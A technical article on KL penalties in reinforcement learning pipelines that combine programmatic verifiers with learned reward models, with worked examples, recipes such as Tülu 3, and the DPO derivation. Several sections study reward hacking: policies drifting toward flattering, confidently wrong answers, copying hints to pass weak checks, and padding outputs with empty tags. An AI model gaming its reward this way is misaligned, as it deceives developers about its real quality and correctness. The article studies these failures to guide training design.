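# KL penalties in training pipelines that combine verifiable rewards with learned reward models

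## The KL penalty and the two kinds of reward

A KL penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that penalizes the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is used during reinforcement learning, after developers have trained the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus and fine-tuned it on instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scoring system gives each one a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model so that responses with high rewards become more likely.

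In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that, for instance, compares a maths answer with the known one. A hybrid pipeline uses both. Developers adopted the KL penalty for RLHF and often drop it for RLVR because they consider a programmatic check hard to exploit. Neither practice fits hybrid pipelines neatly, and their published settings are hard to understand without knowing what the penalty does and where each algorithm puts it.

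### The objective and its optimum

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Seen this way the model is a policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the standard objective, which in the notation used here is

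$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The first term is the average reward $r$. The KL coefficient β sets how much reward offsets each unit of KL divergence, and at β = 0 there is no penalty.

The sum weights each response by the policy's own probability, which makes this the "reverse" KL divergence. If the reference policy gives response A 90% and response B 10%, and training brings the policy to an even split, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If B had started at one in a thousand, the same even split would give a divergence of 2.76, and if B had started at zero, the divergence would be infinite. But if B starts at 10% and the policy drops it and always answers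 A, the divergence is only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. The penalty therefore strongly discourages novel responses but does little to preserve variety. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, value it for discouraging novelty, which they say keeps the optimizer away from degenerate outputs that are almost impossible under the reference policy, and so prevents one kind of reward hacking. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward through a flaw in the reward.

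To estimate the KL divergence without the impossible task of summing over all possible responses, training code samples a response from the policy. It adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) under the policy and under the reference, then subtracts the reference total from the policy total. In *Lecture 10* of a course on the textbook, Lambert advises watching this estimate during a run, since a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

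The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, take the logarithm of $\pi^*$ and substitute it into $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The objective then equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is largest when the policy matches $\pi^*$. In words, the best policy is the reference with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. A large β keeps every factor near one and leaves the reference almost as it was. A small β lets the reward dominate.

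Suppose again that A and B start at 90% and 10%, and that B earns a reward of 1 and A earns 0. The optimum gives B 10.9% at β = 10, 23% at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.5 and 99.96% at β = 0.1. If B instead starts at one in a million, the optimum gives it about 2% at β = 0.1 and 99.8% at β = 0.05. At β = 0.001 the factor is $e^{1000}$, and the optimum is practically the same as with no penalty. Any restraint at such a setting has to come from the penalty's effect during training, in a run that stops well short of the optimum.

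Responses with equal rewards get equal factors, so they keep their relative probabilities from the reference policy even when β is tiny. With a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, the optimum for very small β is the reference policy restricted to correct responses. If the reward instead gives every response a slightly different score, the same β concentrates the policy on whatever scores highest.

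β need not stay fixed. In the first application of RLHF to language models, as Lambert recounts in the lecture, the researchers chose a target for the divergence and had a controller raise β when the policy overshot it and lower β when the policy fell short. Practice has since moved to a small constant, or to none.

### One response, scored four ways

An invented prompt reads, "A coat costs 50 euros. The shop takes 20 per cent off, then adds 10 per cent tax. What does the customer pay? Explain it to a ten-year-old." The model answers 44 euros, with a short explanation.

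A verifiable reward comes from a rule or program. Here the program would extract the number, compare it with the stored answer and return 1, regardless of the explanation. For code, the usual check is a set of unit tests, which run the code on known inputs. Lambert describes both all-or-nothing scoring and partial credit for the share of tests passed.

A learned reward comes from a neural network. The classic form is the preference reward model, a language model with a small added layer that turns a prompt and response into a single score. It is trained on pairs of responses in which a person preferred one to the other. It fits the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that response $i$ beats response $j$ is $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the coat answer scores 1.7 and a rival scores 0.4, the network predicts that people would choose the coat answer about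 79% of the time. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave them unchanged. A score of 1.7 on its own therefore doesn't show whether the answer is good or correct.

A generative judge is a language model that reads the response and writes out a grade. Developers can give it a reference answer, such as "44 euros", and ask whether the response agrees with it. The judge can accept "forty-four euros", which a simple string comparison would reject. Developers can instead give it a rubric with three criteria: the discount comes before the tax, no step is missing, and a ten-year-old would know the words. A response that meets two of the three might earn 0.67. A rubric needs no stored answer, so it can be used for prompts with no single correct answer, such as Lambert's example of explaining opportunity cost, where clarity and helpfulness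 matter. The same book reports that prompted judges tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on reward-model benchmarks.

Whether a reward is verifiable or learned depends on what computes the score, regardless of the subject. When a judge model grades responses against a reference answer, its grade is a learned reward even if it grades only mathematics, because the score comes from a network that can be wrong or fooled.

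### PPO, GRPO and the policy that wrote the samples

Two algorithms account for most of the recipes. Both work with advantages, which measure how much better a response (or a token in it) did than expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) gets the expectation from a second network, the value function, which predicts future reward at each token. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced, does without that network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward $\bar{r}$ from the reward of each response, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation $s$:

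$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}.$$

If one response in a group of four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and the advantages are 1.73 for the correct response and −0.58 for each of the others.

PPO and GRPO also place the penalty differently. In PPO-based RLHF, as Wang and colleagues describe it, the trainer subtracts β times the log-ratio of policy to reference from the reward at each token before computing advantages. Most tokens therefore receive only a penalty, and the score for the whole response is added at the end. GRPO computes advantages from the rewards alone and puts the penalty in the loss as a separate term. The objective in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) has this form. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) argues that the two placements are not equivalent, because a true KL term compares whole distributions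 over the next token, while the version inside the reward uses only the token the model sampled.

PPO and GRPO also limit a second kind of drift, which is easy to confuse with the first. The responses in a training batch come from the sampling policy, a recent version of the model, and the model moves away from that version as the trainer takes several update steps on the batch. Both algorithms track the ratio of new to old probability for each token and use clipping to remove the incentive to push it much beyond a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. The sampling policy is updated for the next batch, while the reference policy stays fixed.

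Clipping limits how much the policy changes in each batch, but not how much it changes over a whole run. If a token's probability rose by a factor of 1.2 in each of fifty successive batches, it would end about 9,000 times higher, even though every increase was within the clipping limit. The KL penalty can also be active when clipping has no effect. Lambert points out that many language-model runs take one update step per batch, so the policy is identical to the sampling policy when the step is computed, and clipping never applies.

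The term "KL penalty" sometimes refers to divergence from the policy that generated the samples rather than from the starting model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) includes a GRPO baseline with a "KL penalty" of β = 0.04 in experiments that train from scratch without a separate reference model, so the penalty measures divergence from the snapshot that generated the samples. Removing it made that baseline collapse when the only reward came at the end of the task. This is good evidence for restraining drift from the sampling policy, but not for or against anchoring a model to its starting point. Recent work on agents, which use tools over many turns, has also shifted attention to drift from the sampling policy. Lambert attributes this shift to long interactions and to small numerical mismatches between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them, which make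 this drift the failure that matters most. A recipe with β = 0 for the penalty against the starting model may still limit drift from the sampling policy quite tightly.

### Why β values do not compare across recipes

Suppose one recipe reports β = 0.05 and another 0.001. The first looks fifty times stricter. It may not be.

The choice of KL coefficient β depends partly on the scale of the reward. The exact solution depends on the reward and β only through $r/\beta$, so multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. A checker that gives 10 for a correct answer and one that gives 1 therefore need different coefficients to produce the same policy, and the scores of a preference reward model have no natural unit.

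GRPO complicates this because it standardizes the rewards but not the penalty. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) starts from the fact that shifting or rescaling the rewards does not change the advantages. A group with reward-model scores of 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.0 gets the same advantages, 1.73 and −0.58, as a group with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so a difference of 0.1 in score counts as much as the difference between right and wrong. PPO code often standardizes too, but Lambert's example does so after subtracting the penalty, which rescales reward and penalty together and keeps their proportion the same.

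The two recipes' KL penalties differ less when measured against the reward gap between right and wrong answers. Suppose the first recipe uses PPO and gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer. The penalty for one unit of divergence is then 0.05/10, or 0.5% of the gap. Suppose the second uses GRPO on a prompt where half the responses are correct. The standard deviation is 0.5, so the standardized gap is 2 and the penalty for one unit of divergence is 0.001/2, or 0.05% of the gap. The fiftyfold difference is now tenfold, and it would disappear if the PPO recipe gave a reward of 100 per correct answer. The GRPO figure also varies within a run. On a prompt where one response in 64 is correct, the standardized gap is about 8, which makes the penalty four times weaker relative to the gap. On a prompt where every response earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and only the penalty remains.

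Even after such conversions the two algorithms do not head for the same place. Vojnovic and Yun analyse the policies at which GRPO would settle, leaving clipping aside, and find that they do not follow the exponential formula. Part of the cause is the standardization. The other part is GRPO's estimator of the penalty, whose gradient at such a point is that of the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. For two responses and very large groups, their conditions reduce to

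$$p - \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\beta} = q,$$

where $q$ is the better response's probability under the reference policy and $p$ its probability at the end. With $q$ = 0.1 and β = 1, GRPO settles at $p$ ≈ 0.59, where the exponential formula gives 0.23. Raise the reward for B from 1 to 10, and the exponential formula jumps to 0.9996 while GRPO stays at 0.59. At β = 0.04, the default that they cite from TRL, a widely used training library, $p$ is about 0.999. They suggest that at such values the outcome may mostly reflect the reward.

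The penalty also depends on how the software estimates the divergence. *AutoRule* (2025) uses the OpenRLHF library, which uses the plain log-ratio for PPO and a different formula for GRPO. The log-ratio is negative for a token that the policy makes less likely than the reference does, so the penalty becomes a bonus for that token. The GRPO estimate is never negative. A reported β is therefore hard to interpret without the algorithm, reward scale, estimator and reference policy, unless it is zero, which always means no KL penalty.

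### Three ways to mix the rewards

A hybrid pipeline can add both scores on a single response. The coat answer would earn 1 from the checker plus its preference score times a weight, which sets how much style counts relative to correctness. Lambert mentions such linear combinations as an option for maths and code, where most recipes use the check alone. Under GRPO, when every response in a group is correct, as often happens on easy prompts, the checker's contribution is the same for all of them and cancels out. Standardization then rescales the remaining differences in the learned score to unit variance, so the learned reward alone determines the advantages, however small its weight.

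Another arrangement uses only one kind of reward for each prompt. The checker scores answers to maths problems, and a reward model or judge scores responses to requests for advice. The developer therefore doesn't have to choose a weight for combining the two rewards, and the balance between them depends on how many prompts of each type the training set contains. Both types still update the same parameters, and the developer has to decide whether to use one β for all prompts or a separate β for each type.

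The third way is to run separate stages. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, trains on preferences first and verifiable rewards afterwards. DeepSeek-R1 begins its reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and later runs a stage that mixes them with preference reward models, so one pipeline can combine these arrangements. Unlike the other two ways, separate stages require the developer to choose whether to change the reference policy between stages. If the model from the end of one stage becomes the reference for the next, the penalty helps preserve what the earlier reward taught, including its flaws, and no longer counts the drift from the earlier stage. If the original model remains the reference, the second stage starts with a nonzero divergence, and the penalty works against the changes from both stages.

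## Why the penalty is dropped for verifiable rewards, and what a learned reward changes

The usual reason for setting β to zero in RLVR is that a program checks the answer, so the policy has no flawed proxy for quality to exploit. A viewer of Lambert's course proposed this explanation, and Lambert broadly agreed in *Post-Training Recipe Evolution and Advice*. Developers and researchers give three more reasons: learning to reason at length takes a model far from its starting point, a reference model uses memory and compute, and training on the model's own samples limits drift even without a penalty. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and a learned reward undermines only some of them.

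### The case for β = 0

An exact check gives full reward only for a correct final answer, so a policy that raises its reward also raises its accuracy. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such a check to train a mathematical reasoning system because they wanted to avoid the hacking that reward models usually suffer from. The reward was 1 for an answer equivalent to the stored one and −1 for anything else. Fractions and square roots are hard for a program to parse, so they had a language model rewrite the problems to make every answer an integer. A problem with the answer $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, for instance, would ask for $a+b+c$ instead. Verifiable rewards are hard to exploit partly because developers prepare the data in this way.

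Yu and colleagues removed the penalty for a different reason. They argue that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without taking it far from where it began, but a model that learns to reason at length diverges a great deal anyway, so they consider the restriction unnecessary. Their system raised Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, from near 0% to 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. But they attribute the improvement to changes in clipping, sampling, loss averaging and the treatment of overlong responses, and none of their comparisons isolates the effect of removing the penalty. The result shows that long reasoning can develop without a penalty, but not how the same system would have performed with one.

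Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also trained without KL regularization in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They used ordinary PPO and simple rule-based rewards, and both response length and benchmark scores kept rising. Their model started from the same base as a comparable 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek run and scored higher on three benchmarks with a tenth of the training steps. The two pipelines differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in results to β = 0.

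More direct evidence comes from *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which used programmatic checks to train command-line agents. Its training runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. According to Lambert, a co-author, a small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe uses β = 0. The team instead stabilized training with higher numerical precision in the model's output layer, larger groups, and more reliable infrastructure, which could make the difference between a collapse at 300 steps and smooth training to 1,000. They also ignored tokens on which the model in training had diverged too far from the sampling policy. They could therefore drop the penalty because they had other remedies for collapse, though these were imperfect too.

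*DAPO*'s claim that the restriction is unnecessary also has a counterexample. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that removing the penalty easily led to collapse when training with rule-based rewards on questions about visual scenes, while a β of 0.0001 prevented it. The paper suggests the nature of the task may be responsible. With a coefficient this small, the benefit must come from the penalty's effect during training.

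Computing the penalty takes extra memory and compute, because the training code has to keep a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, in memory and run every sampled response through it. For a model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each, the copy takes 64 gigabytes. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the extra forward pass adds about a third to the compute of an update. It adds a smaller share to the whole run, because generating long responses often takes most of the time. A hybrid pipeline also has to run a reward model or judge, so the reference model accounts for a smaller share of its total memory and compute.

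The remaining reason is that on-policy training, in which the model learns from responses it has just generated, stays fairly close to the starting model by itself. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) make this case in *RL's Razor*. As Lambert summarizes their study, many policies can earn a high reward on a new task, and reinforcement learning tends to find those with a smaller KL divergence from the original model. They also found that the divergence on the new task predicts how much the model forgets of its earlier abilities (R² = 0.96). In a further experiment, training on the model's own samples accounted for the whole advantage over supervised fine-tuning. Lowering the probability of bad responses, which reinforcement learning also does, made no discernible difference. Lambert's lecture includes an on-policy run in which a model with 7 billion parameters was trained with GRPO and no KL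 penalty (β = 0) for about a million episodes. Its verifiable reward climbed, while its divergence from the reference rose and then fluctuated.

On-policy training tends to keep a model close to its starting point, but it doesn't limit how far the model can drift. This is compatible with the claim that long reasoning takes a model far from its starting point if on-policy training moves the model less than supervised fine-tuning would for the same gain, but more than a strong penalty would allow.

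### What a learned reward takes away

A reference model takes the same memory and compute whether the reward is learned or verifiable. On-policy training also still tends to find a high-reward policy close to the starting one. But a high learned reward no longer reliably indicates a good response. The tendency to stay close is therefore less reassuring, since the nearest high-reward policy may be one that exploits the reward.

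Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer with probability 0.5, an ordinary one with probability 0.499 and an exploit with probability 0.001. The exploit might be a flattering answer that states a wrong conclusion with great confidence. A preference reward model scores the three answers 1, 0 and 3, while a verifier scores them 1, 0 and 0. The exponential formula for the optimal policy gives these probabilities:

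| β | Good, reward model | Ordinary, reward model | Exploit, reward model | Good, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 27% | 1.1% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 11% | 9% | 88% |
| 0.32 | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 0.3% | 85% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.0001% | about 0% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The exploit starts out 500 times rarer than the good answer and scores 2 points more, so the two become equally likely when $e^{2/\beta} = 500$, which gives β ≈ 0.32. With the reward model, the good answer's probability peaks at about 81%, near β = 0.54, and lowering β further makes the policy worse. The average learned score doesn't show this decline, since it rises from 0.76 at β = 1 to 2.7 at β = 0.25. With the verifier, lowering β always improves the policy.

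These are optima, and a real run may stop before reaching them. Before then, the exploit's rarity gives limited protection. Yu and colleagues sample 16 responses for each of 512 prompts per step, or 8,192 in total, so a behaviour with a one-in-a-thousand probability would appear about eight times per step. If one exploit lands in a group with eight good answers and seven ordinary ones, GRPO gives the exploit an advantage of about 3.0 and each good answer about 0.4.

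### True quality against distance from the start

The example assumes a true quality for each answer. With real models, measuring true quality takes many human judgements at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judgement with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label comparisons between responses, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and then optimized a policy against a proxy while tracking the gold score. Overoptimization begins when the gold score starts to fall while the proxy score keeps rising.

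They described the gold score as a function of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$, the square root of the divergence from the initial policy. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d),$$

where $a$ sets the early gain and $b$ sets how soon further optimization does harm. Their paper calls these coefficients α and β, but they have nothing to do with the KL coefficient. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, true quality would peak at a divergence of about 20 and return to its starting level at about 148. Larger proxy models postponed the decline.

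In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty did not improve this curve. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so penalized and unpenalized runs at the same divergence had the same gold score. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run would have done. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, and they left it out of their other reinforcement learning experiments. They caution that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also note that PPO itself slows the drift by limiting each update, and say they do not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

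This weakens the simple argument that a learned reward calls for a KL penalty. If a developer can stop the run at the right moment, the penalty adds nothing in this setting. But that moment is hard to find without a gold model, and stopping ends the whole run. In a hybrid run, accuracy on maths problems may still be improving when responses to the judged prompts have started to get worse. A penalty on only the judged prompts could limit that decline while the maths training continued. Gao and colleagues trained against one learned reward at a time, so their result doesn't show whether this works.

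KL penalties also cannot contain some kinds of reward error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a learned score as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if, under the reference policy, the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential as their size grows. Some policies then reach an arbitrarily high score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference, with no improvement in true quality.

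For example, suppose the reference policy's chance of scoring at least $s$ is $e^{-\sqrt{s}}$. Its chance of scoring at least 100 million is then $e^{-10{,}000}$. A policy that produces such a response one time in a million, and otherwise copies the reference, gains at least 100 points of average reward for a KL divergence of about 0.01. The penalty would outweigh that gain only if β were above 10,000, and for any larger β, there are still rarer responses with high enough scores that the gain would again exceed the penalty.

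With light-tailed errors, by contrast, Kwa and colleagues show that loosening the penalty can keep raising true quality. They searched for extreme scores in existing reward models, and the results were consistent with light tails. The theorem therefore limits what the penalty can guarantee, but it doesn't show that today's reward models fail this way. A reward with a fixed range, such as a verifier's 0 or 1 or a judge's grade out of ten, cannot have a heavy tail. It can still have ordinary exploits like the one in the table, which needed a score of only 3.

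### How a learned reward affects the whole run

In a hybrid run with separate prompts for each reward, the learned reward can also damage behaviour on prompts it doesn't score, because all the prompts train the same weights. Reinforcement learning on one set of prompts can change behaviour on another, often for the better. Lambert describes an experiment in which Chu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to navigate with compass directions and then tested it on instructions that used left and right. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on the unfamiliar instructions from 80.8% to 91.8%.

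Bad habits learned from a reward model can spread to prompts scored by a verifier. For example, a reward model might give slightly higher scores to advice with a long preamble and a confident summary. The policy could learn both habits on advice prompts and begin to use them in maths answers. The maths checker gives a correct answer a reward of 1 with or without the preamble, so it doesn't reverse the change unless the habits reduce accuracy. Without a KL penalty (β = 0), no other term in the objective opposes the change. A KL penalty on the maths prompts would discourage it, because the longer, more confident answers were less likely under the reference policy.

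How far such habits spread has to be measured. Lambert says that models in the Tülu 3 project changed selectively under RLVR, learning maths without getting worse elsewhere. That is encouraging, but those models were rewarded for correct answers. The effects of rewarding style may spread more easily, since almost any response can have a preamble.

GRPO's standardization further increases the learned reward's influence. When all the verifiable rewards in a group are identical, their advantages are zero, whereas scores from a reward model almost never tie exactly, and standardization turns tiny differences into full-size advantages. Training code often adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, a typical constant of 0.0001 shrinks the advantages by only about 1%. Random differences largely cancel out over many prompts,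 but a consistent preference for longer answers does not, and standardization gives it full weight at every step.

The imbalance can grow as training succeeds. *DAPO* reports that the share of prompts with only correct answers kept increasing during its run. In a batch with 256 maths prompts and 256 judged prompts, if 80% of the maths prompts produce a mixture of right and wrong answers early on, the judged prompts make up about 56% of those that affect the policy. If the figure for maths later falls to 30%, they make up about 77%, even with the same data mixture and reward weights. *DAPO* avoids losing usable prompts by discarding those whose answers are all correct or all wrong and sampling more until the batch is full. A hybrid recipe could do this separately for its maths prompts.

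GRPO standardizes the rewards, which can magnify small differences between the reward model's scores, but it does not scale the KL penalty to match. If those differences mostly reflect the reward model's quirks, a KL coefficient β that suits the maths prompts may be too weak for the prompts scored by the reward model.

### Verifiers make mistakes too

Verifiers are imperfect too, so the contrast with learned rewards may be too sharp. Ivison and colleagues asked a language model to review the automatically generated tasks for their command-line agents. It judged that 76.4% had checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and that 10.9% leaked the answer. In the visual-spatial experiments, the model learned to satisfy a format rule with an empty reasoning section. A length reward added to stop this led it to pad its responses with more empty tags.

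Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse what happens when a verifier accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones, which they call hacks. Correctness falls while reward rises whenever the shift from correct responses toward hacks lowers correctness more than the growth in accepted responses raises it. They find two causes of the shift. Hacks that are already common contribute more to the reward gradient, so they tend to reinforce themselves. The change that makes correct responses more likely than rejected ones can also favour hacks, for instance if a hack resembles a correct answer in most respects.

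The starting share of hacks therefore matters. In one set of simulations, both reward and correctness improved when hacks began as 10% of accepted responses. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell throughout.

They then tried it on a language model with half a billion parameters, which had to write out twelve digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was enough to earn the reward. In the main comparison, the model was first trained on a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO with β = 0, the share of answers the verifier accepted had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. The experiment makes hacking unusually easy, since the model starts out producing more hacks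 than correct answers, but it shows that a programmatic reward is not inherently safe.

A verifier's errors still differ in kind from a reward model's. A verifier that scores answers 0 or 1 can reward an exploit as much as a correct answer, but no more. Suppose the verifier in the earlier table wrongly gave the exploit a 1. The probabilities of the exploit and the good answer would grow by the same factor, and at the optimum the exploit would never exceed 0.2%, however small β was. The reward model gave the exploit a 3, which raised its probability to 85% at β = 0.25. Actual training may not follow the optimum, as the digit experiment shows, but a binary verifier that wrongly accepts an exploit at least gives the policy no incentive to abandon correct answers.

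Moya and colleagues also work out what a KL penalty can promise under a flawed verifier. They assume exact gradient ascent on the plain objective, starting from the reference policy. Because the objective never decreases, the KL divergence can never exceed $(1 - p_0)/\beta$, where $p_0$ is the share of responses accepted at the start. A standard inequality then limits the change in the probability of a hack:

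$$|p_H - p_{H,\text{ref}}| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

At the coefficients that developers use, this guarantee can rule nothing out. With the digit experiment's initial acceptance of 69.5% and β = 0.04, the divergence could reach 7.6 and the limit on the change in probability would be 1.95, which is more than the largest possible change of 1. Guaranteeing a change of at most 10 percentage points would take a β of about 15. A small penalty may do much better than this worst case, but only experiments can show whether it does.

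Even a tight bound would limit only how much the policy changes. The penalty depends on the policy and the reference, neither of which identifies the wrong answers among the accepted ones. If the accepted responses form two groups, one correct and one hacked, swapping the labels leaves the rewards, the penalty and every training update the same. An update that suppresses hacks under one labelling therefore suppresses correct answers under the other. Moya and colleagues use this argument to prove that no method relying on the training record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses. A KL penalty helps most when hacks are rare under the reference policy, because staying close to a reference that often hacks preserves the hacking.

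Better information about correctness helped in both the digit task and the command-line experiments. When Moya and colleagues checked the true correctness of every accepted response in the digit task and adjusted the updates accordingly, correctness reached 97.2%. Checking a quarter of them gave 95.2%. Ivison and colleagues used a language model to repair their weak checks. The untrained model scored 49.4% on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Training on the original tasks raised the score to 59.8%, and training on the final, repaired set raised it to 65.6%. They think the repaired checks left the model fewer shortcuts. Improving the check is an alternative to a penalty when the reward is programmatic. A preference reward model is harder to repair because many of its prompts have no correct answer to check against.

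### A penalty with a perfect verifier

The penalty can help even if the verifier never errs. A reward of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect scores a policy that always writes the same correct solution the same as one that writes a hundred different ones. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that with β = 0 infinitely many policies are equally good. A small positive β breaks the tie in favour of the reference policy's own mix of correct responses. That variety matters when someone samples several solutions to a hard problem in the hope that one will work. Models trained with RLVR often improve on a single attempt but lose coverage over many attempts, sometimes falling below the model they started from.

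The same analysis casts doubt on the argument from distance. If the reference policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $A$, restricting it to correct responses produces a KL divergence of exactly $-\ln A$ from the original. That is 2.3 for a pass rate of 10% and 6.9 for a pass rate of 0.1%. At β = 0.001, the penalty in the second case would be less than 0.01, against a reward of nearly 1. In principle, then, a model that occasionally solves a problem can learn to solve it every time without moving far from the reference, and a weak penalty would not prevent this. In practice it may move much farther, because training doesn't necessarily find the nearest correct policy.

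Dymetman also explains why a very small penalty may fail to preserve variety. A language model can easily learn to repeat one correct answer, but it may be unable to reproduce the exact mixture of all correct answers. As β shrinks, any gain in accuracy outweighs any loss of variety, so training favours the narrow policy. In a toy example, a model writes sequences of three symbols, and the nine sequences that begin and end with the same symbol are correct. Each symbol can depend only on the one before it, so the model cannot use the first symbol when choosing the third. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on three sequences, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one. Other policies that the model could represent came much closer to the ideal mixture but were less accurate.

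Extra capacity did not fully solve the problem. When Dymetman let the model take the whole sequence into account, it still collapsed at small β, because the early updates drove it toward a few correct sequences before it could approach the full mixture. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse.

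## Tülu 3: preference learning first, then verifiable rewards with the penalty kept

Tülu 3 is an open recipe that Lambert and a team at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2024, with its data, code and models. It turns Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into assistants in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference learning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The team kept an explicit KL penalty in the reinforcement learning stage, even though the usual argument is that the penalty is least necessary with verifiable rewards.

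### Preference learning without a reward model

Ai2's *Tulu3 Reproduction* lists the commands that produced each model. In the first stage, the base model is trained for two passes on a mixture of prompts and good answers. The second stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model on stored pairs of responses in which a judge, mainly the language model GPT-4o, preferred one to the other. DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples.

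DPO follows from the exact solution to the RLHF objective. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. The predicted preference then depends on just four quantities: the probability of each response under the policy and under the reference. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, DPO minimizes

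$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

β is the KL coefficient in the objective that DPO solves, although the training code never computes a KL divergence. At the start, the policy and reference are identical, so the predicted probability that the preferred response is chosen is 50%. As the policy shifts toward that response, the prediction rises and the gradient shrinks. With a larger β, each shift raises the prediction more, so the gradient fades after a smaller shift. This constrains the policy less than an explicit KL penalty would, because it applies only to the stored responses. The policy can become much more likely to write a response that appears in no pair without directly changing the loss.

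Tülu 3 uses a length-normalized version of DPO, which divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02. Without the division, this adds 2 to the log-ratio for a 100-token response and 20 for a 1,000-token response. With it, both increase by 0.02. Ai2 sets the DPO coefficient to 5 for all three model sizes. For a 500-token response, this is equivalent to multiplying the whole log-ratio by 0.01, so the coefficient isn't directly comparable to the much smaller values in PPO recipes.

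The reference for this stage is the fine-tuned model. Neither that model nor the stored responses change, so a trainer can compute the reference probabilities once and reuse them. PPO generates new responses throughout the run, so it has to keep evaluating the reference model on them.

The preference stage brought most of the improvement over the fine-tuned model, even in mathematics. Ai2's *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B*, the model card for the version with 8 billion parameters, has these scores:

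| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
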